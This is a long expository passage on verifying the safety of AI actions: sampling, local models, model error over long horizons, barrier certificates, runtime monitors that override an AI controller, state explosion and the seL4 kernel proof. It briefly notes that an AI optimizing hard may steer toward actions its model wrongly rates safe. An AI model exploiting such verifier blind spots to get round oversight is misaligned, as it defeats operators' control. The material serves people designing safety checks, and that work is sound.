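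The theorem doesn't apply to the search for the start of the seepage in the embankment, where adaptive choice cut the number of measurements from nearly 1,000 to ten. The location isn't a linear function of the readings, and water that seeps only beyond some point breaks the symmetry the theorem assumes.

The highest risk isn't a linear function either, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a worst-case safety bound. But the plateau has the same effect as a series of zeros, because identical readings don't show which cell to split next.

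### What randomness adds

Random sampling avoids the curse of dimensionality when estimating averages. If the risk lies between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 randomly chosen readings has a typical error of at most 0.01, whether there are three quantities or a million. However, the guarantee holds only with high probability. For example, if 299 independent simulations, with all the unknowns drawn at random, produce no harm, there is 95 per cent confidence that the overall chance of harm in the model is below 1 per cent.

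Estimating risk by random sampling requires a known probability distribution for the unknowns. Under Knightian uncertainty, where that distribution is unknown, the check must find the highest risk, which random sampling can easily miss. If there are 100 quantities, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the dangerous region is a single cell with sides of 0.1, a uniformly random point lands in it with a probability of 10^−100. Krieg and Ullrich report that random methods don't remove the curse of dimensionality when the task is to approximate even very smooth functions everywhere.

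Stefan Heinrich recently proved that adaptive choice can help methods that are already random when the other conditions of the classical theorem hold, a question that had been open for decades. In one example, the task is to recover every entry in a long list of numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 1, using measurements that each return a weighted sum of the entries. Measuring random groups of entries can reveal roughly where the large ones are, and later measurements can concentrate there. Without randomness, an adversary could choose the entries so that every sum was zero.

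*Uniform approximation of vectors using adaptive randomized information* (2024) finds that adaptive choice can reduce the error in this example by a factor of about *n*, the number of measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors. No linear problem of this kind allows a larger gain. *Randomized approximation of summable sequences* (2023) finds a gain of about √*n* when the error is the square root of the summed squares. When the quantity to be estimated is a single number, *Randomized Complexity of Mean Computation and the Adaption Problem* (Heinrich, 2024) finds a gain of up to about *n*^(1/4), or a factor of 10 for 10,000 measurements.

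Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2024), in *On the power of adaption and randomization*, bound how much adaption and randomization together can improve on a method that uses neither. If that method's error falls like *n*^(−*r*), where *n* is the number of measurements, using both can raise *r* by at most 1 for convex and symmetric sets of functions, and by at most 1.5 for convex sets that aren't symmetric. In high dimensions, this could be a large improvement. When *r* is 1/100, halving the error takes 2^100 times as many measurements, but if *r* rose by 0.5, it would take about four times as many. These bounds allow such gains but don't guarantee them for any particular problem.

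### Few combinations of many quantities

The predictions of many large models depend strongly on a few combinations of their parameters and barely on the others. Physicists call such models "sloppy". Models of chemical reactions in cells, which have dozens of parameters, are often sloppy. One meaning of "effective dimension" is the number of combinations that account for nearly all the variation in a model's predictions.

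Suppose a river's level depends on the flow in 100 streams, but only through a weighted total. A model then needs a grid only over that total, and 1,000 cells give a spacing of 0.001. Krieg and Ullrich call such functions ridge functions and report that, with suitable limits on the weights and the smoothness, the number of readings no longer grows exponentially with the dimension. The same is true of some sums of terms that each depend on a few variables. If 100 quantities interact only in pairs, there are 4,950 pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid for each gives 495,000 cells in total. The errors of the terms add up, so a sound bound would need finer grids, but still far fewer than 10^100 cells.

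Another helpful structure is a ranking in which each quantity matters less than the one before. If importance falls fast enough, the number of measurements needed grows only as a power of the dimension *d*, even when nobody knows in advance which quantities matter. But in that case, the method that Krieg and Ullrich describe has to compute with at least 2^*d* unknowns, so nobody could run it for a large *d*.

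A safety check can rely on a small effective dimension only if there is a proved limit on how much the remaining quantities can add to the risk. If three of 100 quantities dominate and each of the others can add at most 0.001 percentage points, the verifier can leave out those 97 and add 0.097 points to the bound. These limits must also hold in dangerous conditions. An embankment's strength has almost no effect on the river's level in an ordinary year, so it would seem unimportant in a model fitted to ordinary years, but it may be the only parameter that matters during a flood.

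### Influence that fades with distance

In systems spread out in space, distant parts may hardly affect each other, and a verifier may then need only a local model. *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* (Rebeschini and van Handel, 2013) shows how a local model can be enough for particle filters, which track a hidden state from partial, noisy measurements. A particle filter keeps many guesses of the complete state, moves each one forward with the model, and gives more weight to those that fit the new measurements. If there are 100 independent places and a guess fits each one with probability one half, it fits all of them about once in 10^30 tries. The number of guesses therefore has to grow exponentially with the dimension, which is around ten million in weather models.

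Their remedy divides the map into blocks and weights the guesses separately in each block, using only that block's measurements. With *N* guesses, the error at any place is at most a constant times

e^(−*a* × distance to the edge of the block) + e^(*b* × size of the block) / √*N*,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. The first term is the cost of ignoring the neighbouring blocks, and the second is the sampling error. The total number of blocks appears in neither term, so the filter works as well on a map of a million blocks as on one of a hundred. Rebeschini and van Handel present this as a proof of concept, and the limit is weaker for places near the edge of a block.

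The result depends on a fading condition, which requires the probability density of a place's next state to lie between *q* and 1/*q* whatever the present state of the system. Here *q* must exceed a threshold that is itself less than 1. The closer *q* is to 1, the less any place depends on its neighbours or its own past. The threshold depends on how many neighbours interact, but not on the size of the map.

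A simpler version of the condition shows why influence fades with distance. A place's next state can depend on its own current state and on those of other places, and each of these can change the next state's probabilities by some maximum amount. If these maximum changes add up to at most ρ for every place, and ρ is below 1, each step shrinks a disturbance to at most ρ times its size. A disturbance needs at least *k* steps to travel *k* links, so its effect at that distance is at most ρ^*k*.

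Work on networked control uses the same idea. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019), by Qu, Wierman and Li, trains controllers that each use information only from their own part of a network. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) sets out when distant parts can be ignored. If each controller responds only to its own and its neighbours' states, and each local reward lies between 0 and *r*, then changes more than *k* links away alter a controller's expected total reward by at most *r*γ^*k*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With *r* = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound falls below 0.01 at *k* = 66.

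This kind of fading comes from the discount, because an effect that takes 66 steps to arrive counts for only a thousandth of an immediate one. A safety specification that counts a flood next month as fully as a flood today has no discount to cause this fading. For rewards averaged over time without a discount, *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves that influence still fades exponentially if the interactions are weak enough.

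### Near a tipping point

Suppose an AI proposes to switch off a substation in a power grid laid out in squares. Each substation that fails overloads three others, each of which fails with probability *p*. One failure causes 3*p* more on average, those cause (3*p*)² more, and so on. If 3*p* is below 1, the expected number of failures more than *k* links away is at most (3*p*)^(*k*+1)/(1 − 3*p*). The table shows how far a local model must reach to leave out at most 0.01 expected failures.

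| *p* | Further failures per failure | Distance to model | Substations within that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 10 links | 221 |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 65 links | 8,581 |
| 0.33 | 0.99 | 916 links | about 1.7 million |
| 0.40 | 1.2 | no limit from this formula | possibly the whole grid |

Between the first row and the third, *p* rises by only 0.13, but the local model has to cover about 7,600 times as many substations. Once each failure causes at least one more on average, a local fault can spread across the grid, and the formula no longer justifies leaving any substation out of the model.

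Rebeschini and van Handel point out that fading can fail in the same abrupt way when *q* falls below its threshold. Physicists call this abrupt change a phase transition. Partial information can also cause one. *Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* (Rebeschini and van Handel, 2014) constructs a simple system in which the influence of the starting state reliably fades. But in the best estimate of the system's state from partial measurements, that influence fades only on one side of a threshold. A verifier therefore can't assume that influence fades in its estimates just because it fades in the system.

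Before relying on a local model, the verifier has to examine every substation to establish that influence fades everywhere. It can examine them one at a time, so a grid of 1,000 substations needs 1,000 small checks rather than a list of all their joint states. If the substations share one design, the uncertainty that matters for the decision may be concentrated in the single number *p*. An operator who knows only that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.4 can't justify any local model, but if a test shows that *p* is below 0.25, a distance of 20 links is enough.

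## Long horizons

A verifier that can model a whole power grid still has to follow it for as long as a failure could spread, and each further step gives the model another chance to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues do the basic arithmetic in a footnote. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy is safe for *n* steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

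(1 − ε)^*n*.

With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, even a flawless proof guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety. Guaranteeing 99 per cent over the same horizon requires an ε of about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller. The real chance of safety may be higher than the guarantee, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

### Refining a thousand steps

If errors at different steps have nothing to do with each other, improving the model at a few steps achieves little.

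| Steps at which the model becomes perfect | Guarantee for all 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 900 | 90% |
| 990 | 99% |

When uncertainty is spread over a long horizon, each time step matters as much as any other. But steps can share a source of error, so a thousand steps don't always need a thousand refinements. If a model of a reservoir is wrong every day because it has the wrong width for the sluice, measuring the sluice once corrects the error for every day.

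The guarantee itself also depends on how the errors are related. In all three rows below, the model has a 0.001 probability of being wrong on any given day.

| How the errors are related | Chance that the model is right for all 1,000 days |
|---|---|
| One hidden fault makes the model wrong every day or never | 99.9% |
| The errors are independent | 37% |
| Exactly one error occurs, on an unknown day | 0% |

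The last row doesn't match the formula because the formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. In the last row, that chance rises to certainty by the final day. A verifier that has only the overall chance of an error for each day must add up the 1,000 chances and subtract the total from 1, which leaves no guarantee.

The drawback of shared errors is that they don't cancel. A model that underestimates the water's rise by 1 centimetre every day is off by 10 metres after 1,000 days, while independent errors of 1 centimetre up or down typically add up to about 32 centimetres. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same effect in estimating a policy's value from recorded data. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the same estimation error accumulates over the whole horizon, so the number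 of samples needed for each transition grows in proportion to the horizon.

### The simulation lemma

A probabilistic model is usually a little wrong all the time, rather than right on some days and wrong on others. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, bounds how such small errors accumulate. For each state, add up the differences between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, and let ε_T be the largest total. For example, if the model gives rain a probability of 0.70 and the truth is 0.71, the two outcomes each differ by 0.01 and the total is 0.02. Suppose every step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the model has the rewards right. Then its prediction of the total reward over *H* steps is out by at most

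ε_T × *H*(*H* − 1)/4.

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because, at each step, up to ε_T/2 of the probability can end up on the wrong states, and every later reward may then be wrong. Over 1,000 days, an error on the first day can affect 999 later rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this bound overcounts, because it keeps adding misplaced probability at every step even after all of it has been misplaced. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. Each step preserves at least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^*t* remains after *t* steps. With ε_T = 0.002, this is the 0.999^*t* of the earlier arithmetic. Over 10,000 steps, the old bound on the error is about 50,000, although the total reward can't exceed 10,000. The new bound of about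 9,000 is valid but hardly more useful.

ε_T alone does not give a better bound. Suppose a dam never breaks in the model, but the real dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each day and stays broken once it does. Each one-day prediction is nearly right, but the forecast that the dam will still be intact in the tenth year is almost certainly wrong.

Model error affects safety checks less than the lemma suggests, because a harm such as a flood counts only once, however long the damage lasts. The error in the probability of harm is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^*n*. This bound at first grows in proportion to the horizon rather than its square. Keeping it below 1 percentage point for 1,000 steps still requires an ε_T of about 0.00002.

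That figure has to hold in every state, whereas tests usually measure a model's average error on existing data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average, but it adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. An AI that searches hard for good plans may depart far from that policy, and towards actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that optimization can favour such actions.

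### Looking ahead by sampling

Even a perfect model doesn't make long horizons easy, because someone has to compute with it. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, found a method whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. It needs only a simulator, and *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the steps:

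1. From the present state, run the simulator *C* times for each possible action, which gives *C* sampled next states per action.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue to a depth of *H* steps.
3. Work backwards. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the states sampled after it (discounted, if later rewards count for less), and a state is worth as much as its best action.

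The size of the world doesn't matter because random sampling estimates averages as well in high dimensions as in low ones. The sampled tree gives a nearly optimal action even though it covers a vanishing fraction of the full tree. But every extra step multiplies the sampled tree by the number of actions times *C*, the number of samples per action. With two actions and ten samples for each, three steps take 8,000 samples, ten steps take about 10^13 and twenty take about 10^26. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) report in *Graph Sparse Sampling* that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for a planner with only a black-box simulator.

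A gatekeeper that checks a fixed policy avoids the branching if all the uncertainty has probabilities attached. It can simulate complete runs, so the work grows only in proportion to the horizon. Knightian uncertainty, which has no probabilities attached, can bring the branching back. If the lock-keeper looks at the river every morning and decides whether to shut the gates, the verifier has to find the worst decision for every day and every state of the river, just as a planner looks for the best one. But the verifier can check each possible habit in turn if the lock-keeper has a single unknown habit that never changes.

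Lev-Yehudi and Indelman avoid the tree by drawing one set of next states at each step and using it for all the actions, weighting each state by how likely a given action was to lead there. The number of samples in their guarantee grows only with the fifth power of the horizon, provided that no action makes any next state much more likely than it was in the shared sample. But the ratio between these two likelihoods can be large. In one of their examples, it grows like the horizon raised to the number of dimensions, so with ten dimensions the guarantee would need samples in proportion to the 25th power of the horizon. This growth is no longer exponential in the horizon, but its exponent increases with the number of dimensions.

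### When a long horizon is hardly harder

In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked whether learning to act well really becomes harder as the horizon grows. They considered an agent in an unknown world with *S* states and *A* actions, acting over repeated episodes of *H* steps. The total reward of each episode lies between 0 and 1. They measured difficulty by the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best one. For every known method, this number grew at least in proportion to *H*, and they conjectured that some such growth was unavoidable.

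In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Wang, Du and colleagues proved them wrong with a method whose number of episodes grows only as a power of the logarithm of *H*. To reduce the number of policies to consider, they round all the probabilities and rewards in every possible world to multiples of a small number and keep one best policy for each rounded world. The number of policies still grows as a power of *H*, but the data needed to compare them grows only with the logarithm of their number. They also reuse data by recording what followed each action in each state and replaying the records to simulate other policies.

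A longer horizon requires a more accurate model, but a longer episode also supplies more observations of the same dynamics. The simulation lemma accounts only for the first effect, which is why long horizons seemed to require more data.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed even the logarithm without losing the best possible growth in the number of episodes. Leaving out logarithms of the other quantities, the agent's total shortfall over *K* episodes, compared with the best policy, is at most about

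√(*SAK*) + *S*^8 *A*^3,

whatever the horizon. For large *K* this matches the best possible result for problems with a single step. For small *K* it is not much help. With ten states and two actions, the second term is 800 million, and since an agent can't lose more than 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative until it has played roughly that many. A more familiar recipe also does well. According to *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025), fitting a world model to data and planning cautiously or optimistically inside it is nearly horizon-free under similar conditions.

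The condition on total reward suits a safety check, since a harm that counts once fits naturally between 0 and 1. The other conditions exclude a good deal:

- The dynamics must be the same at every step. If they can change, there are *H* times as many unknowns, and *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) explains that a factor of √*H* in the shortfall is then necessary. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *H*. An economy that adapts to the AI's actions is a case of this kind.
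- The number of states must be finite and, in practice, small. Some methods handle larger worlds by describing states through a limited number of features, but *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) lists it as an open problem whether a computationally efficient algorithm of this type can be horizon-free.
- The agent must be able to start again. It learns partly from episodes that end badly, and nobody will let a gatekeeper flood a town a few million times to improve its estimates.

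The knowledge that refinement requires depends on the number of separate unknowns, so a long horizon does not by itself make refinement global. If one unknown rule governs a thousand steps, the verifier needs about as much knowledge as it would to model that rule, but if each step brings a new unknown, it needs a thousand pieces of knowledge unless it can find a way to complete the check without them.

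### A condition checked at every step

Engineers usually manage to prove safety over long horizons by giving up prediction. They look for an invariant that no harmful state satisfies, so that checking a single step proves safety for all time. The check doesn't have to look far ahead, but it has to cover every state that satisfies the invariant. In high dimensions this is worthwhile only if the invariant is a simple formula, as *x* = *y* was for the short program.

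A barrier certificate is such a formula. It is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state, with *B* at most 0 at the start and above 0 wherever there is harm. If no allowed step leads from a state where *B* is at most 0 to one where it is above 0, the system can never reach harm. The version with probabilities uses a function that is never negative, is at most *b* at the start and at least 1 in every harmful state, and rises by at most *c* per step on average. The chance of harm within *n* steps is then at most

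*b* + *cn*.

If *c* is 0, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon. (The same fact about quantities that don't rise on average supports the guarantee of Bengio and colleagues.) If *c* is 0.00001, every thousand steps add 1 percentage point to the bound.

### Keeping a way back

Finding an invariant for a clever, unverified AI is hard because its behaviour is unpredictable. The simplex architecture removes the need for one by using a monitor that hands control to a simple, trusted backup controller if the system nears an unsafe state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre of rolling level and pulling up.

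In the black-box version by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, not even the backup controller has to be trusted. The trusted part is a decision module, which always holds a stored plan that it has already proved safe. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and then brings the system to safety.
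3. The decision module checks whether the plan is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays within its limits under every possible disturbance, even if the last command is repeated for ever.
4. If it is, the module stores the new plan and carries out its first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module continues with the old plan.

The proof is a short induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system is always on a safe plan, however bad the two controllers are. Mehmood and colleagues tested this in a simulation where neural networks steered F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks caused a collision on their own, but with the decision module, all 15 aircraft got across while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

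The reservoir example shows how much prediction this saves. Suppose an AI's goal is to keep the water high to generate electricity, and the dam overflows at 50 metres. With the sluice shut, the water rises by at most 1 metre a day in any weather. The sluice takes two days to open, and once open it lets out at least as much as any storm brings in. The river below can carry the flow. The backup plan is to open the sluice and leave it open.

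One morning, the AI asks to keep the sluice shut for another day. The water may rise 1 metre in that time, and if the backup plan starts then, it may rise 2 metres more before the sluice is open. The request is safe if the water now stands at 47 metres or less. At 47.4 metres, the module rejects the request and starts to open the sluice, and the water peaks at 49.4 metres or below.

The module looks only three days ahead, but the town is safe for as long as the AI runs the dam, because the module starts from a new gauge reading each morning and prediction errors don't keep building up. A verifier that had to approve 1,000 days in advance, with no later measurements, would have to allow for a rise of 1,000 metres. If the gauge may be off by 10 centimetres, the module can lower its limit by 10 centimetres, and the same margin is enough on the thousandth day.

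The earlier arithmetic still applies, but to a much weaker claim. The model only has to be right that no day brings more than a metre of water and that the sluice opens in two days; it no longer has to predict the weather. If that claim fails on one day in 10 million, the guarantee holds over 1,000 days with 99.99 per cent probability. The uncertainty that matters to the decision is also now limited to a few numbers, which engineers can study closely. This is a best case for targeted refinement, which works here over a horizon too long for direct prediction.

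### Filters that rely on learned models

Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model of the system, but a robot that works from camera images often has only a learned model, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list. A safety filter trained inside such a model estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can from now on. The filter overrides any action that makes this margin too small, but the margin will be wrong if the model is wrong.

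Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use feedback to correct for this. At every step, their filter measures the distance between what the model predicted and what the camera then showed. It keeps a radius meant to cover most such errors. The radius grows after a miss, up to a fixed maximum, and shrinks while predictions are good. Before allowing an action, the filter searches within this radius of the predicted outcome for the most dangerous outcome, and judges the action by that.

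In one test, the model had learned from 1,500 runs of a simulated car on a normal surface. The researchers then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Some earlier filters check for differences among the outputs of several learned predictors, but here the predictors all made similar wrong predictions, and the car hit an obstacle. The new filter detected the growing prediction errors and steered the car away in time.

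The method's guarantee is weaker than that of the induction proof. With high probability, it limits the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius, but only for runs that resemble those used to set the maximum radius. A limit of 5 per cent allows 50 such steps in 1,000, and all 50 could fall in the seconds before a crash. The method also doesn't turn prediction errors into a probability of harm, and it works only if the model's errors appear while there is still time to react, as they did when the car began to slide.

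### Actions that can't be taken back

Mehmood and colleagues call a command recoverable if, whatever disturbance follows, a permanently safe plan exists from the next state. The plan might be for a car to pull over and stop, or for a drone to fly to the nearest landing place. For a swarm of aircraft, they suggest flying in separate circles until people can intervene, but this is permanently safe only in a model that leaves out fuel.

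Suppose an AI proposes to publish the details of a security flaw, or to release an engineered insect that breeds in the wild. Once the details or the insects have spread, no later command can withdraw them. The recoverability test is still well defined, but it loses its advantage because no remaining plan can undo the release. The module can approve the release only by proving that its consequences will stay acceptable forever. The design was meant to avoid such long-horizon predictions, and feedback comes too late to help.

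Some irreversible actions still have an invariant, or can be given one. Suppose each released insect leaves 0.1 surviving offspring on average. Then 1,000 insects will have about 111 descendants in total before the line dies out, and nobody has to model the ecosystem to predict this. With 1.1 offspring each, the expected population grows without limit. The verdict depends mostly on one number, which experiments in a sealed enclosure can estimate. That number has to stay below 1, though, and evolution may raise it, so the dynamics may change from one step to the next.

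Information is harder to contain in this way because every reader can copy it. The AI's operators can delay the irreversible step, for instance by first telling only the company that can repair the flaw. This gives them some weeks in which they can still change course, and it may remove most of the danger. If they eventually want to publish, the check still has to assess the full consequences then.

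### Harm that builds up slowly

A check that assesses actions one at a time can pass them all and still allow a disaster. If each of 100 independent actions has a 0.9 per cent chance of causing a flood, all of them meet a ceiling of 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one flood is about 60 per cent. The remedy is to set a ceiling for the whole period and let each approved action use up part of it. With 1 per cent to share among 100 actions, each gets 0.01 per cent on average. A safety bound that was good enough for a single action may then be too loose to be useful, so a long horizon requires more precision at every step.

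Physical damage can build up in the same way, and delay makes it worse. Suppose a plant leaks 5 tonnes of a chemical into the ground every year, the chemical takes 30 years to reach the town's wells, and 100 tonnes would poison them. A monitor at the wells would read zero for 30 years. By then, 150 tonnes would be in the ground, and closing the plant would be too late to prevent the poisoning. Checking the total leaked instead, and requiring it to stay below 100 tonnes, would stop the plant within 20 years. This check needs no model of how groundwater moves, because the wells can't receive more than the plant has leaked.

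Slow change can also remove the ability to undo an action. If the sluice rusts while the AI keeps it shut through a dry year, it may take four days to open, and every approval that assumed it would take two was a mistake. The operators can guard against this by opening it once a month and timing it. They can do so because they know that sluices rust, just as the rule for the plant depends on someone knowing that the chemical is poisonous. If the gradual harm is that people forget how to run the dam without the AI, it is less clear what the decision module should measure, or at what level it should refuse.

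## State explosion in systems with many parts

A dam with one sluice has few enough states for a verifier to check them all. Suppose instead that an AI runs a waterworks with 20 parts (pumps, valves and gates), each of which can be in ten states. The parts have 200 individual states in total, but any state of one part can occur with any state of the others, so the waterworks has 10^20 joint states. A computer that checks a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years. Each additional ten-state part would multiply that time by ten.

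In this example, the time is spent working out what the parts can do together, even if the operators know the rules of every part exactly from the manufacturers' manuals and a model of all 20 parts fits on a few pages.

Even a single path to harm can be too long to write down. A mileage counter with 20 wheels takes 200 entries to describe, but if it starts at all zeros and the harmful state is all nines, the shortest path to harm has 10^20 − 1 steps.

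### What the number of parts does to the check

Deciding whether a system with many parts can get from one joint state to another is a PSPACE-complete problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as any others in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for solving them.

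This result leaves a loophole. Call the size of the description *n* and the number of parts *k*. For any fixed *k*, a verifier can search the joint states in a time that grows roughly like *n*^*k*, which is a fixed power of *n*. The hardness therefore comes from systems with more and more parts. An engineer who never has more than 20 parts might hope for a method that takes

*f*(*k*) × *n*^*c*

steps, where *c* is a constant and *f* may grow as fast as it likes. The number of parts would then add a large factor to the cost, but it would no longer be an exponent on the size of the parts. The table compares a search of all the joint states with an imaginary method that takes 2^*k* × *n*² steps, for 20 parts and a billion steps a second.

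| States per part | Entries in the description | Search of all joint states | Imaginary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 3,200 years | 42 seconds |
| 100 | 2,000 | 3 × 10^23 years | 70 minutes |

Some problems that look equally hard do have methods of this form, such as finding a loop through exactly *k* points of a network. There is very probably no such method for finding *k* points that are all linked to one another.

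Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2002), in *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, showed that there is very probably no method for checking systems of synchronized parts in *f*(*k*) × *n*^*c* steps either. Parts are synchronized if they take certain actions together. The paper covers problems ranging from deciding whether a system can reach a given state to deciding whether two systems behave alike. For each problem, such a method would mean that classes of problems theorists believe to be distinct are the same.

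The proof that reachability is hard to check builds a computer out of the parts. For a program that runs on *k* cells of memory, *k* parts each hold the contents of one cell, another part holds the current instruction, and another holds the position in memory where the program is working. All *k* + 2 parts move together, so each joint step is one step of the program. The system can reach a certain joint state exactly when the program can finish successfully. A fast reachability check would therefore give a fast way to predict the outcome of any such program, which theorists think is impossible.

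The result still holds if only two parts move at a time, and if no part ever has a choice about what to do next. Some questions about only the next few steps also very probably have no method of this form, even if *f* can depend on the length of the question as well as on *k*.

This result still concerns the worst case. Any method will be slow on some systems, and the systems in the proof are effectively computers, in which any cell may affect any other. If 20 pumps never affect one another and the specification is that none of them jams, the verifier can check each pump separately and look at 200 states in total.

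### Avoiding the joint states

Symbolic representation replaces a list of states with a formula. Suppose the waterworks is safe as long as at least one of its 20 parts is in its "open" state. A formula with 20 terms expresses this and covers about 9 × 10^19 joint states. The verifier uses such a formula and the rules of the parts to compute a new formula covering all the states the system can reach one step later, and repeats this until no new states appear. The method works as long as the formulas stay short. Most sets of joint states have no short formula, because there are far more sets than short formulas, so the method relies on the system having some structure.

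Symmetry reduces the number of cases when parts are interchangeable. If the 20 parts are identical and the specification treats them alike, the verifier can track how many parts are in each of the ten states and ignore which ones they are. That leaves 10,015,005 cases, which take a hundredth of a second to check. If one part differs from the rest, the number rises to about 69 million, and if all 20 are different, it returns to 10^20.

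Another approach is to simplify each part before combining them. *Automated Compositional Abstraction Refinement for Concurrent C Programs* (Chaki, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2003) does this for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. The tool merges states within each program and combines only the simplified versions. If it finds a path to harm, it must test whether the path is real, but it can test one program at a time, because a sequence of events is possible for the whole system exactly when each program can perform its own share. If one program can't, the path is a spurious counterexample, and the tool adds detail to the model of that program.

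On small examples, the models were 2 to 11 times smaller than those from a method with only one kind of simplification, and on some larger examples more than 100 times smaller. Chaki and colleagues describe this as delaying the explosion, since the simplified parts still have to be combined. If each of 20 parts shrinks from ten states to three, the whole has about 3.5 billion joint states. The computer needs less than four seconds to go through them, but with 40 such parts it would need almost 400 years.

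### Promises between neighbours

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids combining the parts. The verifier proves each part safe on its own, under an assumption about how its neighbours behave, and then proves separately that the neighbours satisfy that assumption.

Suppose two dams stand on the same river, and the controller of each has a million states, which depend on things like water levels and electricity prices. Together they have 10^12 joint states. The lower dam can always let out 50 cubic metres a second, so its lake stays below 40 metres as long as the upper dam never releases more than that. The upper dam has a valve that limits the release to 50, but the valve would fail if the lower lake rose above 40 metres and flooded its motor. The verifier proves two statements:

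- If the upper dam has released at most 50 cubic metres a second until now, the lower lake will stay below 40 metres for the next minute.
- If the lower lake has stayed below 40 metres until now, the upper dam will release at most 50 cubic metres a second for the next minute.

The argument avoids circularity by moving forward one minute at a time. Both promises hold at the start, and each holds for another minute if both have held so far, so there is no minute in which either could first fail. The verifier has checked two million states instead of 10^12, and each proof represents the other dam by a single number. If the owners replace the upper dam's software, only the proof about the upper dam has to be redone.

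A small change to the design makes the promise much longer. Suppose the lower lake is so small that any release from above overflows it unless the lower gate is open in the same minute. The upper controller follows a complicated timetable that repeats only after a million minutes. The lower controller has a copy and opens its gate in exactly the minutes when water is due. The two controllers never communicate. The town is safe, but a limit of 50 cubic metres a second is no longer enough to prove it.

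The verifier finds a path to harm in which the upper dam releases water in minute 3, when the gate is shut. It adds "no release in minute 3" to the promise, then finds the same problem in minute 4. The promise is strong enough only once it rules out a release in every minute that the gate is shut. By then it contains the whole timetable, and the proof about the lower dam has to include a full description of the upper one.

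As with the short program where *x* = *y*, the single fact that both controllers are always at the same place in the timetable would be enough. But this fact is about the internal state of both controllers, so a promise about the water that passes between them can't express it. The engineers could also change the design so that the upper dam sends a signal one minute before each release and the lower gate opens whenever it receives the signal. The promise would then shrink to "no release without a signal".

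### A proof for an operating system

The kernel of an operating system is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel is correct. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof shows that the C code always behaves as a much shorter specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop, and can't be subverted by malformed requests. These results assume that the hardware, compiler, assembly code and boot code work correctly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C.

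The kernel's proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on top of it. In the model, a user program may do anything to the memory it has access to, so the proof covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs alike. Nobody had to model these programs, because they can reach the kernel only through a fixed set of requests.

Promises inside the kernel could have become too large to manage. If a routine pauses halfway through its work to let other activities use the processor, it must first leave everything in the state that each of them relies on, and each of them must leave things as the routine needs them. The promise would then involve nearly the whole kernel. Klein and colleagues avoided most of this by designing their kernel to handle one event at a time and to check for interruptions only at a few chosen points. They left machines with several processors for later work.

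The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. Designing and writing the kernel itself took 2.2 person-years. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, such as "every reference points to an object of the right type". Every kernel operation has to preserve all of them, so a new invariant for one part of the kernel creates work in all the other parts.

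The cost of later changes gives an idea of how local the proof is.

| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimizations | small | in proportion to the change |
| A request that combines several existing ones | one day's programming | less than a week |
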